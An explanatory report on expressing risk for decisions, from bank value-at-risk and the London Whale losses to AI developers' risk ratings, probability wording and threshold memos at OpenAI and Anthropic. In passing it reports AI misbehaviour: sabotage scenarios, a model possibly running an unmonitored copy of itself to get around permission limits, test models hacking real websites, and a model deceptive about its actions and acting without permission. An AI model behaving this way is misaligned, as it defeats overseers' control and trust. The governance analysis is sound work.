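A risk committee had approved the model even though the bank's internal reviewers had found the spreadsheet process prone to error. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the position, and some risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge them.

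On 10 April, the portfolio lost about $400 million, roughly three times even the old model's figure. A month later, the bank announced a $2 billion loss, went back to the old model and nearly doubled the VaR it had reported for the first quarter. The final loss was at least $6.2 billion.

*JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* reported soon after the announcement that experts disagreed about how far VaR was to blame. Executives couldn't have foreseen a loss of billions from either model's figure, so a correct spreadsheet alone wouldn't have warned them. But the office was above its limit under the old model, so without the new figure somebody would have had to cut the position or openly approve the breach.

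The bank had other warnings. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisories in the first four months of 2012. Early in the year, another of the bank's measures estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year in very bad conditions, but managers in the office dismissed the figure. The executives therefore had a second number, and what they mainly lacked was a rule requiring somebody to act on it.

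JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), which announced the bank's internal reviews, lists changes that its directors had approved. The board's risk committee would get more systematic reports on important model risks, on how managers set significant limits, and on what they did after significant breaches. The bank also cautioned that regulators and others might view the facts differently, but the internal reviews and the Senate report both found that the new model understated the risk.

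### Why people still want one number

Banks kept using value at risk (VaR) after the 2008 financial crisis and JPMorgan's 2012 "London Whale" trading losses. VaR expresses different risks in a shared unit. Without one, JPMorgan chairman Dennis Weatherstone couldn't have compared a currency position with a bond portfolio at the end of the day. An AI executive dividing one budget between cyber and biological safeguards also has to compare different kinds of risk.

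An executive who receives ten indicators still has to combine them, and will probably do so in their head. Nobody else can check how much weight each indicator gets, and the weights may be different next month. If the formula is published, critics can at least identify bad weights and propose corrections.

A numerical limit also makes it easier to investigate how a breach was handled. JPMorgan's office could get back under its limit only by reducing its risk, getting the limit raised or changing the model, and investigators could later find out which it had done. If the bank had instead called the portfolio's risk "elevated but manageable", there would have been no breach to investigate.

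Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for discussion. Software that cuts off an AI agent attacking another company's network needs a rule it can apply in seconds, even if people review the decision afterwards.

These are good reasons to calculate one number, but the developer can still show the figures behind it, just as Weatherstone's page could have included more than one number.

### Attempts to put a number on AI risk

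Campos and colleagues want developers to state the risk they will accept as probability multiplied by severity over a set period. This gives one comparable figure, but it hides the difference between a 10% yearly chance of 60 deaths and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of six million, since both come to six expected deaths a year. A hospital system could prepare for an attack that kills 60, but no country could absorb six million deaths in the same way.

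For harms that are hard to measure, Campos and colleagues suggest describing an event and limiting its probability, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This removes the need to estimate the damage, but under this wording a broken pump and a national blackout would count equally.

To connect a test score to a probability, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes dividing an attack into steps and asking experts how a model with a given score would change each one. It argues that early estimates must rely heavily on experts because there are few precedents, and notes that the American nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement. The comparison is only partly helpful, because nuclear experts can draw on equipment failure records and an expert on Larch would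 have nothing similar.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this kind of approach to cyberattacks. It estimates the risk without AI, then how that risk changes with a model's performance on cyber tests. Human experts and language models both supply estimates. These go into a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each event depends on other events. Sampling from the network many times produces a range of outcomes. The results include the proportional increase in expected harm, the attack stages where AI helps most, the uncertainty in the total, and the factors that cause most of that uncertainty.

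A simplified version for Larch shows how quickly such a range can widen. Suppose yearly deaths are the product of four quantities: the number of gangs, attacks per gang, the chance that an attack succeeds, and deaths per successful attack. Experts know each quantity to within a factor of three either way, with 90% confidence. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of 3^√4, or nine, either way. A central estimate of one death a year would then have a 90% range of about 0.1 to 9.

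If the errors all go in the same direction, perhaps because the experts share a mistaken belief about how skilled the gangs are, the factor is 3⁴, or 81, and the range runs from about 0.01 to 81 deaths. A sampling program built on independent errors would produce the narrower range no matter how many samples it drew.

The proportional increase in harm is often easier to estimate than the total harm. If Larch doubles the chance that an attack succeeds and changes nothing else, expected deaths double regardless of how many gangs there are. But if a developer reports only the doubling, readers can't tell whether expected deaths rose from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 10 to 20.

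The detailed model may be more useful than its final figure. If the experts thought that gangs usually fail when they try to spread through a hospital's network, the developer could build a test of that step. It would learn more from a good result on that test than from a slightly better estimate of the total.

### Testing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to print a range next to the number. For the five experts, "1%, estimates from 0.01% to 10%" fits on one line and shows the executive that the decision depends on whom they believe. But a range covers only the errors that somebody included in the calculation. If JPMorgan had used the same spreadsheet to put an interval around its $66 million, the interval would have contained the same mistake. Printing the old and new models' figures side by side for a few months would have been more informative, since a gap of $66 million is hard to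 miss.

Reporting the worst case would have drawn attention to the score of 20 for theft and to JPMorgan's estimate of $6.3 billion. But it is hard to decide how bad a case to include. Almost any capable model could contribute to a catastrophe if enough things went wrong, and an executive who acted on every such case would never release anything. Worst cases are more useful with a probability, or at least a list of what would have to happen.

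Veto rules let any one of several indicators stop a release. If each protection had to score at least 50, the model with an average of 76 would fail because one of its protections scored 20. Campos and colleagues proposed the paired thresholds that Stelling and colleagues later looked for. Under these thresholds, development stops if a protection falls short.

In this scheme, the danger threshold, the required protection and the acceptable risk depend on one another, so fixing two determines the third. Suppose the best filter Larch's developer can build lets 3% of attempts through instead of the required 1%. The developer must then either start holding back models at a score below 35% or admit that it accepts more risk. Campos and colleagues expect developers to adjust the danger threshold in practice, because they have few protections against the most serious harms.

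Vetoes also produce false alarms. Larch's cyber test flags 10% of harmless models. If a developer had ten independent tests like this, each with a veto, at least one would flag a harmless model 65% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 10%, each test could flag only about 1% of harmless models. If the developer raised the warning levels to achieve this, the tests would miss more of the dangerous models. A few vetoes on the most serious threats are therefore more practical than a veto on every row of the dashboard.

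JPMorgan's 330 breaches show that a limit has little force if managers can carry on after crossing it. The power to change the limit matters as much as the limit itself. If the executive who wants to release a model can also raise its warning level or approve a new scoring method, the veto depends on that executive's restraint. Campos and colleagues want an audit function that is separate from the decision-makers and can challenge their decisions. For a veto to hold, that function would also need to review changes to the scoring method before they take effect.

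The last remedy is to report the average loss beyond the cut-off, which banks call expected shortfall. In the earlier example, it is $12 million for portfolio A and $1 billion for portfolio B, so it distinguishes the two. In 2016, international banking regulators agreed to replace VaR with expected shortfall in their rules on how much capital banks need to cover trading losses.

Larch's developer could use the same idea. Its limit applies to the chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, which the developer estimated at 2.4 in 10,000 a year without restrictions. If such an attack would kill 60 people on average, the expected toll is about 0.014 deaths a year. If it would kill 6,000, the expected toll is 1.44, or 100 times as large. Both cases count the same against the limit, but reporting the average number of deaths as well would show the difference.

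The average beyond the cut-off depends on the events with the least data. A bank with a year of prices has only two or three days beyond its 99% cut-off, and Larch's developer has no attacks to average. Suppose it imagines 100 possible attacks, of which 99 kill 60 people each and one kills 100,000. The average is about 1,060 deaths. If a reviewer persuades the developer that the largest attack is impossible, the average drops to 60, so the developer should list that attack separately and say why the average includes or excludes it.

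## What "low risk" and "cannot rule out" tell an executive

Developers often give their overall judgement as a word instead of a number. Anthropic has done this several times for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Its scenarios include a model that writes much of a company's code and hides a security flaw in it, and a model that helps with safety research and spoils the results. Anthropic's ratings from October 2025 to August 2026 use almost the same words, but much of what changed is in the surrounding text.

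### Ten months of ratings

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the first rating as practice for duties that the company's policy would impose once its models became more capable. The rating is in a separate report, Anthropic (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated Claude Opus 4.6, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026) repeated that rating alongside ratings for three other dangers.

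Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April and covered Mythos Preview, a much more capable model available only to selected customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers a newer model released in two forms: Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone. The August rating comes from a 186-page report that thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes at length.

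| Date | What Anthropic rated | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and similar models | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | Unreliable on complex tasks, poor at covering its tracks, unlikely to have stable dangerous goals |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" | No evidence of consistent dangerous goals, little ability to hide them, monitoring |
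| April 2026 | Harm from misaligned actions by Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" | Better aligned, but more capable and used with more autonomy |
| June 2026 | Alignment risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Very low" | Assessment unchanged, though general release opened new routes to harm |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, including an unreleased "Model 2" | "Low" | Increased uncertainty |

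Anthropic changed what it was rating, although a chart of these five ratings would make them look like repeats of one measurement. In February, it counted a model's innocent mistakes in high-stakes work as sabotage. In April, it excluded them, which narrowed the category. It also counted "significantly harmful" outcomes instead of catastrophic ones, which probably widened it, and left out harm from customers' use of Mythos Preview because so few customers had it.

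A rating can also be out of date by the time it is published. The pilot report relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August 2025 and came out in late October. By then Anthropic had two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it said the rating didn't cover.

The most useful words in the table are April's "higher than for previous models", because they show the direction of change, which an executive who remembered only "very low" would miss. The risk could be higher even though Anthropic found Mythos Preview to be the best-aligned model it had released, because a model must both attempt something harmful and succeed to cause harm. If a new model is half as likely as the old one to make the attempt but four times as likely to succeed, it poses twice the risk. Anthropic concluded that safeguards must improve faster as models become more capable, and that simply maintaining them would let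 the risk rise.

Anthropic revised the update three days after publishing it. In the first version, the company said it believed it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. In the new version, it claims a path to significant improvement, and only for the kinds of failure already found in Mythos Preview. The rating stayed the same, so a dashboard that tracked only the rating would have shown no change.

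The executive summary of the June system card mistakenly rated alignment risk "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after the card's date. Readers can't catch such a mistake by comparing the rating with the evidence unless someone has defined the boundary between "low" and "very low".

The February report also shows how a summary can hide differences between ratings. Anthropic rated automated research "very low", sabotage and known types of chemical or biological weapon "very low but not negligible", and new types of weapon "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It then summarized all four as "low". The summary is fair, but an executive who read only that sentence wouldn't know which of the four worried Anthropic most.

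Each rating also has to cover two risks. One is the risk Anthropic's models add on top of the risk from other developers' models. The other is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In April, Anthropic gave the same answer for both, but a dashboard should label them separately because they could differ next time.

### Why "very low" became "low" in August

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The passage that thezvi quotes emphasizes uncertainty instead. It describes the risk from the scenarios Anthropic studied as "very low" based on its arguments, but out of caution rates it "only low due to increased uncertainty".

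Both accounts can be right, because the incidents may have made Anthropic less sure of its argument without showing that its models were more dangerous than it had thought. Much of the argument relies on Anthropic's monitoring, which would probably have found signs by now if the models often acted on dangerous goals. But thezvi points out that models in Anthropic's own tests had unintended internet access and hacked real websites, and that Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted a review. Since Anthropic missed those incidents, it has less reason to be reassured when its monitors find nothing.

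The word "low" therefore carries both an estimate of the risk and Anthropic's confidence in that estimate. Readers will naturally take the change as a change in the estimate. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it as a higher estimate of catastrophic harm. The distinction matters because an executive might restrict the models if they had become more dangerous, but might first pay for better monitoring and more realistic tests if the argument had become weaker.

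In February, Anthropic had already separated the level of risk from the uncertainty around it, calling the risk from new weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". In August, "very low, but with more uncertainty than in June" would have been much more informative than "low".

There is still a good case for moving the rating. Suppose a developer's argument, if sound, puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 a year, but if the argument is flawed the risk is 1 in 1,000. If the developer is 99% sure the argument is sound, the overall risk is

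0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000,

or about 2 in 100,000. If its confidence falls to 90%, the overall risk rises to about 11 in 100,000, more than five times as high, even though nobody has found anything new about the model. If "very low" meant less than 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to change the rating. thezvi reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, and would rate the risk "low" even if he accepted all of Anthropic's main claims.

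Addition may also explain part of the change. Anthropic's total includes the risk that somebody deliberately trains a model to misbehave, which thezvi notes Anthropic rates "low" by itself. A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if "low" means the same thing in both places, the overall rating couldn't have been "very low", however confident Anthropic was about the rest.

Outside reviewers also judge the level of risk separately from the quality of the argument. According to Bowman and colleagues, both reviews of the pilot report accepted its risk level but doubted some of its evidence and reasoning. METR (2026) was harsher about the "very low" rating for automated research in February, finding that the report didn't adequately support it. That finding is about the argument, so the risk itself could still have been very low.

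### What "cannot rule out" asserts

A developer can rule out a danger only if the evidence puts its probability below an acceptably low limit, and can show that the danger is real only if the evidence puts that probability above a very high limit. Suppose Larch's developer sets these limits at 1% and 95%.

| What the developer writes | Probability that Larch is dangerous |
|---|---|
| "We have ruled out that Larch is dangerous" | Below 1% |
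| "We cannot rule out that Larch is dangerous" | 1% or more |
| "We have shown that Larch is dangerous" | 95% or more |

After its cyber test, Larch had an estimated 2.4% chance of being dangerous. The developer therefore cannot rule out danger, although Larch is about 40 times as likely to be harmless as dangerous. "Cannot rule out" would also be true if the chance were 90%, so an executive who reads it still needs to ask for the probability and the limit the writer used.

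"Cannot rule out" can also make ordinary uncertainty sound one-sided. Larch's interval runs from 19.5% to 40.5%, so the developer can't rule out a true success rate above the 35% warning level. It also can't rule out a rate of 20%, but a memo is unlikely to mention that.

A developer may also be unable to rule something out because it has done little testing. Suppose one developer has 30 independent runs without misbehaviour and another has 300. Neither can rule out a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%. If both write only that they "cannot rule out misbehaviour", readers won't know that one has ten times as much evidence as the other. The second developer could instead write "We have ruled out a rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.1%".

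The standard of proof can change within a single document. In the April update, Anthropic can't "definitively" rule out that someone corrupted a model's training data. Hardly any safeguard could meet that standard, so the admission isn't very informative. Elsewhere, Anthropic can't "confidently" rule out that unusual prompts would lead Mythos Preview to try something like running an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers. This is more informative, particularly because Anthropic adds that such a copy could help the model get around limits on its permissions while completing a task, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

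The opposite phrase, "found no evidence of", needs the same care. Anthropic found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had consistent dangerous goals, but a model good at hiding its goals could have produced the same result. Anthropic therefore argued separately that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. Anthropic also considered how earlier models had behaved in use, and didn't think any of these arguments was enough on its own.

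"Cannot rule out" can be a good reason for precautions, because wrongly releasing a dangerous model may do far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one. But a developer that acts at low probabilities should expect most of its warnings to be false alarms. If it issued 100 warnings, each with Larch's 2.4% probability of being right, it would expect only two or three correct warnings. OpenAI's warning that Astra might be Critical turned out to be right, and an executive who remembers that might expect the same of the next such warning.

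### How people read words for probability

Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, found that people read such phrases very differently. In 1951, he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

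Kent's survey was informal, but later experiments found similar problems among the public. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The sentences used terms such as "very likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability above 90%. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's definitions, and others saw numerical ranges printed in the sentences.

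Readers tended to interpret the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the intended meaning. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a later study covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

If executives read risk ratings the way the volunteers read the IPCC's terms, they would take "very low" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended. That is uncertain, since the volunteers were members of the public reading about the climate, and the IPCC's terms at least have official definitions. But printing a range beside each rating takes almost no effort and will probably help, whereas a glossary at the back of a memo probably won't help much.

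A developer that admits uncertainty may lose only a little of its readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as migration or global warming, either as a single number or with some statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the uncertainty was in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower, while a numerical range reduced trust very little.

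These were public facts, and no participant had to decide whether to release a product. Still, the results give a developer little reason to hide Larch's interval and some reason to print "19.5–40.5%" instead of "subject to some uncertainty".

### Scales that separate likelihood from confidence

American intelligence agencies and the IPCC both define their probability words and have a second scale for confidence.

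| | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest likelihood category | "Almost no chance", 1–5% | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% |
| "Very unlikely" | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| "Likely" | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Confidence levels | Low, moderate, high | Very low, low, medium, high, very high |
| What confidence depends on | Quality of the sources and reasoning | Strength of the evidence and agreement among experts |

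The American standard also forbids analysts to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. A reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only "high" or only "unlikely". Separate sentences make it clearer that the likelihood describes the event and the confidence level describes the evidence.

A developer can't use either scale unchanged. An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" on the American scale but not on the IPCC's. Both scales are also too coarse for rare disasters. Larch's estimated yearly risk of 2.4 in 10,000 exceeds its limit of 1 in 10,000, but both figures are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale and below the lowest American category.

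A scale in steps of ten would work better. The developer could define "very low" as a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000, "low" as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and so on. Larch would then be rated "low" and its limit would be the top of "very low", so the labels would show that it was over the limit. The developer would need a separate scale for each severity of harm.

### Rewriting "low risk" for Larch

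Suppose a draft memo rates Larch's cyber risk "low" without defining it. The developer could replace "low" with the following entry, which uses the figures assumed earlier for Larch.

| Part of the rating | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Larch, released without restrictions, enables a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people within a year |
| Likelihood | About 2.4 in 10,000, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 5 in 10,000 |
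| Limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Confidence | Low, because one team did the testing and there are no past attacks to check the estimate against |
| Evidence that would lower it | Security experts attempt a realistic attack with Larch's help and fail: 0.3 to 1.4 in 10,000 |
| Evidence that would raise it | The experts succeed: 11 to 18 in 10,000 |

The range in the second row comes from repeating the earlier calculation with a prior of 2% or 20% instead of 10%. The ranges in the last two rows depend on how far the experts' attempt and the original test make the same mistakes.

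The confidence rating reflects uncertainty that the range leaves out. Every figure is calculated on the assumptions that a dangerous Larch would have a 1% chance each year of causing a deadly attack and that the cyber test catches 80% of dangerous models. If either assumption is badly wrong, the true risk could be well outside 0.5 to 5 in 10,000.

This entry is more useful to an executive than "low". The range includes the limit, so the existing evidence doesn't settle whether Larch is acceptable. The experts' attempt is worth waiting for because it could change the answer in either direction. But even if they fail, the risk could be slightly over the limit.

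### Do numbers give false precision?

In the pilot report, Anthropic explained that it used words because its staff didn't understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. An executive might treat "2.4 in 10,000" as a measurement, although much of it rests on judgement. The figure may also reach a board slide without its range and confidence level.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues ran survey experiments in which national security professionals considered proposals for risky operations, with the probabilities given in either words or numbers. Participants who received numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more willing to gather further information. Critics of numbers had feared that they would make decision-makers too bold.

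When participants had to assess probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose judgements were least accurate. This suggests that numbers in a developer's memo may help the executive who reads it but lead the expert who wrote it to claim too much. Training and a record of past estimates could help the expert, who should also explain in the memo how they reached each figure.

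Vague categories also lose information that good forecasters have. In another study, Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to categories like those the intelligence agencies use, which made the forecasts less accurate. However, these forecasters could learn from outcomes they saw within months. Nobody has that kind of record for catastrophes caused by AI, so the second digit in Larch's 2.4 probably means very little, and "roughly 1 to 10 in 10,000" might be the most precise estimate the developer can defend.

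When experts can't agree to within a factor of 100, it may be more honest to give a comparison than a probability. Anthropic's staff could defend "higher than for previous models" in April without agreeing on a number, and an executive could respond by asking whether the safeguards had improved enough to keep up. But a comparison can't show whether a model is within a fixed limit. The executive needs at least a rough probability to judge that, and will have to supply their own if the memo gives only "low".

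## How a threshold memo supports a decision

The developer estimates that releasing Larch without restrictions would create a 2.4 in 10,000 yearly risk of a deadly attack, which is above the developer's limit of 1 in 10,000. An executive who knows this still has to decide what to do with Larch. A threshold memo should give the executive a recommendation, the evidence for and against it, and the results that would change it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish procedures for preparing similar documents.

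### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's staff write one report on what a model can do and another on whether its safeguards are good enough. They do this for every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and for changes that could make an old report wrong, such as publishing a model's weights or letting customers train the model further.

| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | Staff | Run the automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, and compile the results |
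| Capability finding | Safety Advisory Group | Find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive |
| Safeguards Report | Staff | Match each route to severe harm with protections and assess the residual risk |
| Safeguard finding | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or other terms of release |
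| Decision | Chief executive or designate | Accept or reject the recommendation |
| Oversight | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Ask for reports and review the decision, which the board can reverse |

Larch scored below its warning level, so it could leave this process at the second stage. Nobody would then have to write a Safeguards Report, and the executive might never learn that the filter for attack code is untested. OpenAI does start work on safeguards early when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but Larch's 2.4% chance of being dangerous is too low to count as likely. To continue assessing Larch, the group would have to ask for a deep dive, such as the security experts' attempt at a realistic attack.

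If the group reaches the safeguard finding and isn't satisfied, it proposes changes, which OpenAI wants to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This is sensible, since engineers can't learn what to fix from a bare refusal. But it also means that an executive will usually see a route to release in the recommendation, so the group should state plainly in the memo when it wouldn't release the model today.

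Under Appendix B of the framework, the group's chair makes any final decision the group needs. A group that split four to three can therefore submit the same recommendation as a unanimous one. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The appendix has no rule about passing on minority views.

OpenAI wrote this procedure in April 2025, when it had no Critical models, and it expected to update the framework before it had one. For Critical models, the framework contains little more than a promise to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under that framework and described in a separate post the safeguards it thought the rating required. Constantin had reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but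 OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement by early December. For now, a memo on a Critical model has to spell out the safeguard standard, because readers can't look it up in the framework.

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to a capability threshold. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking users for permission. A memo covering only the model's capabilities would have missed both problems.

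### Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report covers several models at once and appears every few months, so it is closer to a periodic review than to a memo about one launch. For each threat model, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds it recommends for the whole industry and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching safety standards. Anthropic could therefore report that it had crossed a threshold, fallen short of the standard and decided to go ahead anyway, as long as it explained why the benefits justified the risk.

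In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had promised in the previous one. If it began using a powerful model internally between reports, it must explain how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Suppose Larch's developer had promised to test its filter every month and then skipped two months. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the developer would have to mention the gap in its next report and discuss what it meant for the level of risk.

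At Anthropic, the drafters' colleagues check the draft report for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive all of these comments with the report, and the board and the trust later receive the internal ones. Directors can therefore read internal objections that the drafters rejected. OpenAI's published procedure doesn't guarantee that its board will see such objections.

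Anthropic's procedure is also weaker in that the same two people judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what to do with the models. At OpenAI, a separate group assesses the safeguards before the chief executive decides.

### When competitors would pose the risk anyway

Suppose the developer's executives want to release Larch now. They could make the marginal-risk argument that a rival already sells a model just as useful for attacking hospitals, so most gangs that would use Larch would otherwise use the rival's. If that is true of seven gangs in eight, Larch adds only an eighth of the 2.4 in 10,000, or 0.3 in 10,000, which is well within the limit.

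The argument may be correct. If gangs would carry out the same attacks with the rival's model, holding Larch back protects few patients. Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose their chance to do safety research.

But the rival can use the same argument about Larch. Each company would then report an added risk of 0.3 in 10,000, even though the gangs pose a risk of about 2.4 in 10,000 with both models available, and withdrawing both would remove that risk. Larch's figure also depends on what the rival does. If the rival fixed its own filter, the gangs would turn to Larch, and Larch's added risk would rise to 2.4 in 10,000 without any change to Larch.

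Anthropic has used this kind of reasoning in its policy from the start, and Williams and Freund trace how its use grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened the exception to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It still gave the impression that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund think that keeping this promise while relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

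Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead allowed itself to go ahead openly at a high level of risk, with extra explanation and approval. The table compares its rules with OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers |
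| What the company must show | The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's | How competitors compare, how much the comparison mattered, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation |
| Who approves | Chief executive or designate, as usual | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the trust if the argument plays a major role |
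| What the public learns | That OpenAI has changed its safeguards, with information to support the comparison | The analysis in the Risk Report, apart from any redactions |

Anthropic doesn't explain why the board and the trust must approve, but there are good reasons to require it. Executives can test most claims about their own model, but a marginal-risk argument depends on a competitor's safeguards, which they know mainly from what the competitor publishes. Almost every developer in a race can also make this argument, and the people most likely to make it are those who want to launch. Directors and trustees are further from the launch schedule, and a vote makes them share responsibility for a decision they could otherwise claim only to have heard about.

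The executives presumably decide whether the argument played a "major role" when they send the report up. This leaves a gap in the rule, because they could approve the report themselves by describing the comparison with competitors as one consideration among several. A safer rule would depend on whether they would have made the same decision if no competitor existed. For Larch, they would not have, because 2.4 in 10,000 is over the limit and only the comparison brings it down to 0.3.

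OpenAI's conditions set a stricter factual test, since the other developer must already have the dangerous model. But they apply only when OpenAI lowers the safeguards it requires. In ordinary reviews, its Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's poor safeguards could therefore influence a recommendation without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

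Comparison with competitors can also make a company stricter. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is about to build a model that can automate AI research, and that no competitor will do so soon, it has committed to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

A better remedy would be to remove the disadvantage of being careful. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI now cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause in training as a reason for common standards. If every developer had to meet the same standard, a marginal-risk argument would be harder to make. Until then, Williams and Freund prefer Anthropic's open approach to a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they doubt that a report admitting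 unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause.

### What the law requires in writing

Developers now have legal reasons to write some of this down. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the website TensorFeed. In the EU, developers can choose to follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

To meet both sets of rules, OpenAI documents its risk assessment and safeguards for each model its Frontier Governance Framework covers. OpenAI calls this document a Safety and Security Model Report, and the Californian term is a Transparency Report. Williams and Freund add that the Californian act requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

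The closest thing to a threshold memo is OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks. OpenAI records why it considers those risks acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts inform the text.

Suppose Larch's developer later released it in the three products that the cyber test covers. The developer might write that the risk is acceptable because security experts couldn't carry out a realistic attack with Larch's help and because 300 attempts to get past the filter all failed. The justification would no longer hold if somebody published a working method for getting past the filter, if new tools raised Larch's score above 35%, or if the developer added Larch to a product with wider access to the internet. Staff can check each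 of these conditions. A condition such as "if the risk materially increases" would be much less useful, because nobody could tell when it was met without repeating the whole assessment.

A developer may dislike writing such specific conditions because critics can use them to show that it should have acted. But specific conditions help the executive, who can ask a named person to watch for each one.

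All this is OpenAI's own account of its duties, and a regulator might expect more detail. OpenAI's legal framework and its main safety policy define severe harm differently, so a memo should also specify which definition it applies.

### How to summarise a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For Larch, the claim might be that releasing it in three products keeps the yearly risk of a deadly attack below 1 in 10,000. The evidence includes its 30% score. The argument is that models scoring below 35% usually can't carry out most of an attack for people without hacking skills. A summary can easily leave out the argument. For example, "Larch scored 30%, below the warning level" gives the evidence and implies the claim, but doesn't explain how they are connected.

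The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI treats safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and is working on a framework to codify its practices. thezvi thinks the plan would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but isn't sure it would be enough. Anthropic, by contrast, now promises less than it did. Williams and Freund report that it once committed to an "affirmative case", explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, when a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at a higher threshold, but doesn't unconditionally commit to making one itself.

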